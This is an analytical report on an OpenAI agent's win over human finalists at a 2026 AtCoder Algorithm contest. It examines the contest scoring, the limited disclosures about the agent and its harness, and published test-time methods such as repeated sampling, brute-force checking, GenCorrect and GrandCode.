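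The only earlier snapshot is from two hours into the contest, when no human had solved more than one problem. tour1st must therefore have solved at least two of A, B and D in the remaining five hours. The low counts at two hours may mean that even A and B, the two lowest-scoring problems, were very hard, but they could also reflect finalists who spent the first two hours on D.

### Two different pairs of hard problems

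None of the twelve human finalists solved C or E. D and E have a reputation for exceptional difficulty, but at least one finalist solved D.

| Problem | Points | Did observers rate it exceptionally difficult? | Did any human solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | No | Yes |
| B | 900 | No | Yes |
| C | 1,500 | No | No |
| D | 2,500 | Yes | Yes, at least tour1st |
| E | 2,500 | Yes | No |

E is the only problem in both pairs. Searches found no explanation from a finalist or maroonrk of why someone solved D but nobody solved C, so the reasons below are conjecture.

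#### The scoring favoured D

Suppose a finalist has solved A and B and has time for one more serious attempt. C would add 1,500 points and D would add 2,500. To maximise the expected score, the finalist should choose C only if the chance of solving it is at least

2,500 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 1.67

times the chance of solving D. Someone who thought they had a 30 per cent chance at D would need a 50 per cent chance at C to make C the better choice. So a finalist could sensibly work on D while believing that C was easier.

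Finalists who wanted to win had an even stronger reason to attempt D. Solving A, B and C gave 3,300 points, while solving D and either of the two lowest-scoring problems gave 3,400. First prize was also more than three times as large as second, so it made sense to take risks.

A weak point of this explanation is that it has to hold for all twelve finalists over seven hours. A finalist who had made no progress on D by the fourth hour had good reason to try C, and it would be surprising if none did. If the finalists could see the live standings, they also knew that the agent had solved C early, which might have encouraged them to try it.

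#### C may have been harder for people than its value suggests

maroonrk may simply have misjudged C. It may have depended on one key idea, with little sign of progress until a contestant found it, while D may have been a longer problem on which a strong contestant could advance step by step. In that case C would be a bad problem to be stuck on, even if its full solution were shorter.

The agent's success with C doesn't rule this out, since C may have suited a language model better than a person.

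#### Some finalists may have come close

No human solved C, but that doesn't mean none of them understood it. A finalist might have had the right method and spent the last hour on one failing test, and the result would look the same as if they had never read the problem.

The finalists' submissions would help considerably in deciding between these explanations. Many rejected programs for C would suggest that the finalists tried it and found it too hard. If there were hardly any, they probably spent their time on other problems, though some may have worked on C for hours without submitting a program. Searches did not find any results from the open contest either.

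The scoring gave finalists a reason to prefer D regardless of what they thought of C, so it probably explains part of the result. It seems less likely to explain all of it.

### "Lose gracefully to LLMs"

Before the contest, nine of the twelve finalists filled in an AtCoder questionnaire that asked what they hoped to achieve. Only ksun48, the second-highest-rated finalist, mentioned AI, writing "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models). ecnerwala wrote "Win it all!", and tour1st hoped to "Reach Top 11" out of twelve.

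ksun48's answer was a joke, but it was also a forecast by someone in a good position to make one, and it was right about the losing. Whatever ksun48 scored, it was at least 4,000 points less than the agent. Searches found no comments by any of the finalists after the match, so how they felt about the result, or whether they thought the contest a fair comparison, is unknown.

To win the Humanity Prevails Award, a finalist would have had to solve all five problems with a lower penalty time than the agent's. If tour1st had solved E as a fourth problem, the score would have been 6,800, which would not have been enough. As the best human, tour1st presumably still received the ordinary first prize.

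OpenAI instead received two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division. Understanding AI reports that the Heuristic Division was just as one-sided, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score there, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

There seems to be no such estimate for the Algorithm Division, and it would be harder to make one. In a heuristic contest, people can usually keep improving their score a little at a time, so an expert can extrapolate from their progress. On C and E, the humans still had a score of zero after seven hours, and it would have stayed at zero until somebody had a complete solution, so their scores can't be used to estimate how much longer they needed.

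## What is known about the agent that OpenAI entered?

Nearly all the public information about the agent comes from Borys Minaiev's appearance on the final's livestream, as reported by The Decoder. Minaiev said that the system consisted of a model and a small harness, the software that runs a model and manages its attempts. The harness was meant to scale up test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a problem. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and the system had no internet access. Minaiev had expected the system to solve all five problems, but said that six months earlier the team could not have solved most of them.

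Searches found no technical report on the entry and no post by a team member that adds to this. Minaiev was well placed to know, and no other source contradicts him. But the source is a news site's paraphrase of a few live remarks, and the words "comparable" and "small" are imprecise.

### A model comparable to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, introduced GPT-5.6 as a family of three models, with Sol the strongest, Terra a mid-priced alternative and Luna the cheapest. At first only a small group of partners could use them. OpenAI released them generally on Thursday 9 July, probably the day of the final, after a staggered rollout that the US government had requested, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

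OpenAI therefore had a working GPT-5.6 about two weeks before the contest. If the agent ran on that model, "comparable" is an odd word for it. The agent may have used a different version or a separate internal model of similar strength, or Minaiev may just have been careful about a product not yet on general sale.

The three models also differ a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the release announcement, reports that Sol scored 83 per cent, Terra 68.3 and Luna 58.5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. The older GPT-5.5 scored 72.5, so only Sol improved on it. Minaiev presumably meant Sol, since OpenAI had no reason to enter one of the weaker models. The announcement includes results from dozens of tests, but not from the AtCoder match.

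OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document, describes the models' training in general terms. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The models learn to write out a long chain of thought before answering, to try different strategies and to recognise their mistakes. Contest problems suit this training well because a computer can check the answers, but it is unknown how many such problems OpenAI used.

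Minaiev's comparison with six months earlier suggests that the agent's ability was very new. By his estimate, the January 2026 system would not have solved most of the five problems, so it would have solved two at most. Unless those two were D and E, it would have scored at most 4,000 points, from C and one of the 2,500-point problems, and tour1st would have won with 4,300. This is only an estimate, since the problems were new that day and the team is unlikely to have had time to run its January system on them before he spoke.

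### A small harness

"Small" probably describes the amount of code in the harness. It doesn't indicate how much computation the agent used, because a fifty-line script can start ten copies of a model or ten thousand.

The commercial version of GPT-5.6 has two settings for hard problems. With "max", a single copy of the model has more time to explore alternatives and check its work. With "ultra", four agents work in parallel by default, and OpenAI also tested sixteen on two benchmarks. The default ultra setting raised Sol's score from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The contest harness may have resembled ultra, but Minaiev did not make that comparison, and OpenAI could have run far more than four agents for a public match.

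Even a simple harness can make a large difference. Three weeks after the final, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described Sol's results on a set of puzzle games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, condensed the record of a long session so the model could continue. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reported Sol's new overall score as 38.3 per cent.

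Nobody has said whether the contest harness used either setting. But a seven-hour contest is also a long session, and running GPT-5.6 on similar problems without a suitable harness may give much worse results than the agent achieved. It is therefore unclear how much of the agent's success came from the model and how much from the harness.

### No internet access

"No internet access" presumably means that the model could not search the web or open pages, since the agent's programs still had to reach AtCoder's judge. The restriction matters because there was an open contest on the same five problems, and the agent might have found somebody else's idea for D or E online. Without web access, it had only the problem statements, the judge's verdicts and whatever the model had learned in training.

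### OpenAI's earlier contest entries

OpenAI first entered the World Tour Finals in the 2025 Heuristic Division, where its model came second to Przemysław Dębiak. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help and that OpenAI did not reveal which model it was. Understanding AI describes it as an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* calls it "specially adapted", which could mean the same thing or that OpenAI had prepared it for this contest.

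Later that summer, an OpenAI system scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students. It placed sixth when ranked with the 330 human participants. The year before, OpenAI's system had narrowly missed a bronze medal and finished ahead of only about half the field.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI solved all twelve problems from the September 2025 ICPC World Finals within the students' five-hour limit and would have placed first. The best human team solved eleven, and Google's system solved ten.

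OpenAI said much more about its ICPC entry than about its 2026 AtCoder entry. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and that the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, each on the first submission, so all the rejected submissions were for the twelfth. Rohaninejad also said that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC and had used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever".

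OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 systems may have been rather similar, even though they were described differently. Software of some kind must have passed solutions from one model to the other in 2025 as well, and the lack of a "bespoke" harness that year may only mean that nobody wrote the software for that contest. The descriptions therefore don't show that OpenAI added a harness in 2026 because AtCoder's problems were harder.

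Understanding AI says the 2025 models weren't good enough for the Algorithm Division but cites no test. The claim can be true despite a perfect score at the ICPC two months after the 2025 finals, because the ICPC was easier. The best university team there solved eleven of twelve problems in five hours, while the best human at the 2026 Algorithm final, which had a much stronger field, solved three of five in seven hours. Minaiev's remark about January 2026 also supports the claim.

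### What OpenAI has not disclosed

| | ICPC World Finals 2025 | AtCoder Algorithm final 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 and an experimental model | One comparable to GPT-5.6 |
| Harness | None made for the contest | A small one |
| Internet access | No | No |
| Could it run code? | Yes | Undisclosed |
| What chose the submissions? | The experimental model | Undisclosed |
| Rejected submissions | Eight, all on one problem | Several on D and E, total unknown |
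| Number of parallel attempts | No figure found | Undisclosed |
| Computing power and cost | No figure found | Undisclosed |

The agent could probably run code, since the ICPC system could and GPT-5.6 can write and run small programs as it works. If so, the agent could have checked its solutions against a brute-force program before submitting them. Finalists test their programs too, so this would not have been an unfair advantage in itself.

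How the agent chose its submissions affects how much credit it deserves for judgement. If the harness submitted every plausible program, it relied heavily on AtCoder's judge to separate good ideas from bad ones. The agent was much better at recognising a correct solution if a model rejected hundreds of candidates and submitted only a few. The official standings would help show which happened, since penalty time reflects incorrect attempts.

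The cost could be anything from hundreds of dollars to a very large sum. OpenAI charges $30 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Sol writes, and in its June preview it announced a fast service that would produce up to 750 tokens a second. At that speed, one copy writing for the whole contest would produce

750 × 25,200 seconds = 18,900,000 tokens

which comes to about $570 at the standard price, not counting the text the model reads. A thousand copies would cost about $570,000. These figures are only illustrations, since the agent's speed and the number of copies are both unknown.

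It is also unclear whether people intervened during the seven hours. OpenAI said that its 2025 Heuristic model ran on its own, but searches found no such statement about the 2026 agent. Restarting a crashed program would hardly matter, but moving computing power from D to E at the right moment might have helped considerably, and a hint about the solution would have made the result partly human. There is no evidence that anyone did any of these things, and a useful hint for C or E would have been hard to get, since none of the twelve finalists solved either problem.

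OpenAI has not published the agent's reasoning on problems D and E. The accepted programs would show which methods worked, but not how the agent found them or what it tried first.

### How equal were the conditions?

The agent and the finalists had the same problems, judge and seven-hour limit. The most obvious difference was computing power. Hacker News commenter amluto objected to the 2025 ICPC results on this ground, comparing the models' computing power to giving a human team a week instead of five hours. The commenter added that a model can memorise an enormous amount, while an ICPC team may bring only 25 pages of notes.

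At AtCoder, 24 copies of a model working for seven hours would put in a total of 168 hours, or one week. But a person working for a week can build on earlier ideas, while separate copies all start from the beginning unless the harness passes results between them. They are more like 24 contestants in separate rooms, where a correct program from any one of them is enough to score. The twelve finalists were a smaller group of this kind, and in their combined 84 hours none of them solved C or E, though they may have spent little of that time on C.

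The objection that the agent relied on memorised methods seems weaker here than at the ICPC. AtCoder's finals reward new ideas, and memorised standard methods would not have been enough to solve problems D or E. They may still have saved the agent time on A, B and C.

The agent's programs had to pass the same hidden tests as everyone else's, which is the usual reply to complaints about computing power. The tests show whether the solutions were good enough to count, but not whether the agent solves problems better than tour1st for a given amount of effort, or whether it found its solutions at a reasonable price. If OpenAI spent half a million dollars, the result would be just as valid, but far fewer people could afford to repeat it.

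Unequal computing power is common in such matches. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that outscored the best human on the 2026 IOI problems. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, but the summary of conditions does not mention a limit on computing power. The paper explains how the system used its extra computation, which OpenAI has not done for its agent. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable on those tests "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". OpenAI's account of the AtCoder match falls well short of that standard.

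OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals. This could hardly have affected the judging, but a sponsor may have some influence over the terms of a match, and AtCoder published no limit on the agent's resources. However, OpenAI also sponsored the 2025 finals, and its model lost that year.

OpenAI could also choose when to compete. It stayed out of the Algorithm Division in 2025 and entered a year later, when Minaiev expected a perfect score. A company that enters contests only when it expects to do well will build a record that makes its models look more reliable than they are. This does not weaken the 2026 result, because AtCoder had announced the match in advance and OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat.

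## How can extra computation turn failed attempts into a solution?

OpenAI has not described its harness in detail. Several published methods, including two from OpenAI's older systems, can produce a correct program after hours of failure. Any of them could explain the late solutions to D and E, but there is no evidence that the agent used a particular one.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest method is to run the model on the same problem many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one run may find an idea that the others missed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

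1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts (*p* = 0.001), this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The model would almost certainly solve the problem within 5,000 attempts, although someone who watched only the first hundred would probably conclude that it couldn't.

Success rates this low do occur. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists how often an early version of its o3 model solved each of 102 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model had 1,162 attempts at each problem. It succeeded between one and nine times on ten problems and never on 23. The model might still have been able to solve some of those 23, since a model with a success rate of 0.001 would fail all 1,162 attempts about 31 per cent of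 the time.

The same list shows that a problem's difficulty for humans can be a poor predictor of a model's success. On Codeforces' difficulty scale, where higher means harder, o3 solved a problem rated 2900 in 690 of its attempts and one rated 2000 only once. Problem C may be a similar case.

Repeated sampling can also make up for a weaker model. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. The small model Tmax-9B solved 84.0 per cent of one task set with 32 attempts at each task, while the much larger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8 per cent with one attempt. When GLM-5.2 also had 32 attempts, it solved more than Tmax-9B.

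### When attempts share a wrong idea

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* is above zero. Suppose that on nine hard problems out of ten, every attempt starts from the same wrong idea and fails, while on the tenth, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. The average success rate is still 0.001, and putting that average into the formula gives a 99.3 per cent chance of solving a problem in 5,000 attempts. In fact, 5,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about one in ten.

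Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper limit in such cases. They also found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem after accounting for its difficulty. A shared wrong idea therefore shows up as a very low or zero *p* for that problem, and if *p* is zero, more attempts will not help.

Switching to another model may not help either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports tests of ten models on 280 chains of 20 successive programming requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 5.4 per cent if the positions had been independent. On 19 chains, all ten models failed all eight of their attempts. The failures may have coincided because some requests were harder than others, rather than because the models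 made the same mistake.

### Finding the correct program in the pile

A correct program among 5,000 wrong ones helps only if the harness submits it. When OpenAI tested o3 on Codeforces problems, it ranked the 1,162 programs for each problem with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions. Ten of the problems had between one and nine correct programs. The submissions included a correct program on only four of these, so o3 failed the other six despite having written a correct solution to each.

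A common way to choose without a judge is to take the most common answer among the attempts. This fails when that answer is wrong, and more attempts then make it more likely to be chosen. Correct answers are often in the minority on hard problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found many maths problems for which correct answers were rare among 10,000 samples.

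AtCoder's judge makes this much easier, because it identifies correct programs almost perfectly and a rejection adds only five minutes of penalty time. Filtering the programs before submitting them still helps. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 programs are correct, and that the harness's own tests pass all 5 along with 1 per cent of the wrong ones, or about 50. If the harness submits these in random order, it will get about eight rejections on average before the first success, which adds roughly 40 minutes of penalty time. If the tests pass only 0.1 per cent of the wrong programs, it will get about one rejection on average.

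*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that if wrong programs sometimes pass the final check, extra attempts cannot raise accuracy above a certain level, however much computation is available.

### Checking against brute force

A harness can filter out many wrong programs by comparing their output with a brute-force program's output on small random inputs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) includes an example from an ordinary AtCoder contest. A player has two rows of cards, each showing a letter or a wildcard. The player may rearrange each row and must replace every wildcard with one of the letters a, t, c, o, d, e and r. The program must decide whether the two rows can be made identical. Each row can have up to 200,000 cards.

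The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a slow program for this problem that is practical only for rows of up to ten cards. It gives the right answer on those rows, so it can be used to test a fast program written for long ones.

Suppose that a fast program counts the letters correctly but lets a wildcard stand for any letter. With one card in each row, there are 27 × 27 = 729 possible inputs. The program is wrong when one card is a wildcard and the other is one of the 19 letters that a wildcard cannot become, such as b. This happens in 2 × 19 = 38 inputs, or 5.2 per cent. By the same formula as before, 100 random tests have a chance of

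1 − (1 − 0.052)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.5%

of exposing the mistake. Each test takes almost no time, and a failed test also gives the model a specific input to study, which AtCoder's judge does not.

Random inputs are much less useful for catching a mistake that appears only on rare arrangements. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 64 candidate programs per problem on test inputs and chose the one that agreed most often with the others. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the official test inputs led to better choices than 64 random ones. They then trained a model to study two candidate programs and construct an input on which their outputs differ. These inputs worked considerably better than random ones.

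Having a model write its own brute-force program goes back at least to *ALGO* (2023), and recent models do it without a harness instructing them to. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on 网易 by the Chinese technology outlet Xin Zhiyuan, describes a test on a game problem from a Codeforces contest held five days earlier. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, after almost 110 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in twelve and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in fifteen and a half, and both programs matched a brute-force program on every small case. Xin Zhiyuan did not submit either program to Codeforces' own judge.

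Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution in its first run. After seven and a half minutes, it produced a command to write a brute-force program and check its conjecture, but the command never ran because the testers had switched off its tools.

### GenCorrect

Repeated sampling leaves *p* unchanged, because each new attempt uses no information from the earlier ones. If feedback from failures could raise *p* from 0.001 to 0.01, the next 500 attempts would have a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success, the same as 5,000 attempts at the original rate.

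GenCorrect, the method behind NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IOI, uses feedback in this way. The IOI gives partial credit. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks such as versions with smaller inputs, and contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe a loop of four steps:

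1. The model writes up to 200 programs in parallel, and the harness discards those that do not compile.
2. The harness compares the programs' code and sorts them into ten groups that differ as much as possible. It picks one program from each group.
3. It submits these ten, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. The harness writes a new prompt containing the problem, the best score so far on each subtask and a few of the earlier programs with their scores. The prompt tells the model to choose one unsolved subtask and allows it to discard the earlier programs completely.

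Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. NVIDIA tested the method with a smaller and a larger model on the 2025 IOI problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 of 600 points.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, after one round | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, after five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Best of 200 attempts, with all of them scored | 461 | 505 |

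The smaller model gained 177 points, from 291 to 468, without any further training. But the last row suggests that its first 200 programs would have earned most of those points if all of them had been submitted. The harness could submit only ten, and it left out many of the best. Much of the gain in later rounds therefore probably came from finding, within 50 submissions, what submitting all 200 programs would have found. The later rounds also generated as many as 800 more programs, so the improvement after round one can't all be attributed to the feedback.

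The results on the 2025 ICPC problems are more relevant to AtCoder, because both contests accept or reject a program without partial credit. The larger model solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 ICPC problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. This is probably because a plain rejection gives the model very little information, unlike a subtask score, which shows which part of a solution works.

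For the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA made several changes to the larger system. To get many more attempts, it stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent of the available points. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, ran them all on 100 test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

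This system scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It used up to 760 graphics processors, and the IOI did not supervise the run or count it in the official ranking. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard version of GenCorrect scored between 495.0 and 545.8, averaging 521.7, so the special changes may have added little. At least one of the standard runs would have finished just behind the best human.

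### GrandCode

GrandCode, from the DeepReinforce team, goes further and changes the model itself during a contest. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a main model that solves problems, two smaller models that help it, and a component that generates tests.

A classifier first rates each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. On easy problems, the main model writes many solutions in parallel. On harder ones, a small model proposes a property that might simplify the task. For a Codeforces problem about repeated values in a list, for example, it might propose that the answer is the largest distance between the first and last appearance of any value. GrandCode checks this on small lists with a brute-force program. If the check finds a counterexample, the small model revises the proposal. Otherwise, GrandCode adds the property to the main model's prompt. Another small model summarizes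 long reasoning so that the main model can continue from the summary.

GrandCode's test component looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. The team tried this on 50 Codeforces problems. With basic tests, 42 of the programs that passed GrandCode's checks also passed the official judge. With the improved tests, 48 did, and after the system used the judge's rejections to generate more tests, all 50 passed.

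If a problem is still unsolved, GrandCode uses reinforcement learning on that problem alone. It generates solutions and gives zero reward to any that fail when checked against a brute-force program. The rest earn more reward the faster they run relative to that program. GrandCode then adjusts a small set of parameters added to the main model to make the best solutions more likely, and tries again with a record of its earlier attempts. Unlike GenCorrect, which changes only the prompt, this method changes the model.

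On a benchmark of 100 problems, most of the improvement came before any contest began:

| Stage | Solved, out of 100 | Hardest problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 | 4 |
| After training on worked solutions, with summaries | 72 | 7 |
| After general reinforcement learning | 81 | 13 |
| After further learning on individual problems | 85 | 15 |

In March 2026, GrandCode placed first in three live Codeforces contests and solved every problem in each. Two were Division 2 rounds, which are aimed at lower-rated contestants. The third, Round 1088, was also aimed at the strongest contestants. GrandCode finished it in about 100 minutes, so the result provides little evidence about problems that remain unsolved after three hours.

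The conditions were also irregular. Codeforces has rules against AI-generated submissions, and the team entered under a different username each time. The team submitted some solutions separately as soon as they were ready, but held back the full set until the human contestants had nearly finished. The delay lowered GrandCode's score, but the ranked account may not show every rejection because some solutions were submitted separately.

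### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's earlier work went in the opposite direction, from a complicated harness to a simpler one. Minaiev contributed to the 2025 paper on these systems.

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI built o1-ioi, a version of its model o1 with extra training on programming. The harness divided each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. It ran the programs on 256 random inputs that the model had helped create, and grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input. It then ranked the groups by a learned score, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs, failures on the public examples and earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI had tuned these penalties on problems from earlier years.

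With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points. Submitting 50 programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold, without any selection. The model had already written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection method had missed them under the 50-submission limit.

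The later model o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, with the 50-submission limit and a much simpler rule for choosing submissions. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI had not taught o3 a particular way of checking its work, but during reinforcement learning the model learned to write a brute-force program and compare its output with that of its fast one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that this made the hand-written selection unnecessary.

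o3 was a stronger model than o1-ioi in general, and OpenAI tested it after the contest, so better programs as well as better checking could explain its higher score. It still relied on more than a thousand attempts per problem, but it no longer needed the complicated code for choosing between them.

### Fast on A, B and C, slow on D and E

With any of these methods, an agent should solve some problems quickly and others only after hours of failure. With repeated sampling, the time depends on *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that a harness completes 1,000 attempts an hour. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 100 takes six minutes on average, and one with a rate of 1 in 3,000 takes three hours. The first problem could be A, B or C and the second could be D, even if the agent worked the same way on all of them.

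GenCorrect would solve the easy problems in its first round and then retry the hard ones using the judge's feedback. If the agent worked this way, its early rejections on D and E would have helped it find the later solutions. GrandCode would also solve easy problems first, because it begins its slow learning process only after direct attempts have failed. So would a single copy of a model that reasons for hours and checks its own ideas. With any of these methods, a harness could move computing power to D and E once the agent had solved the other three.

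The solution times are too few and too imprecise to separate these possibilities. Even if the agent used only repeated sampling, we could infer little about its success rate from a solution to D after about three hours. If it made 1,000 attempts an hour, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of solving D within three hours at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 attempts, and still about a 26 per cent chance at 1 in 10,000. If the method is also unknown, many more explanations fit the same result.

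Minaiev's description, "a model with a small harness", is a slightly better clue than the timeline. It sounds more like o3's simple arrangement, or a short feedback loop, than GrandCode's collection of separately trained models. GrandCode could also search the web and consult an online encyclopedia of number sequences, while the agent had no internet access.

The rejected programs for D and E might help show whether the agent passed information from one attempt to the next. If later programs corrected specific mistakes in earlier ones, it probably did. Unrelated programs would fit independent sampling better, but they wouldn't rule out feedback, because GenCorrect is designed to submit programs that differ from each other.
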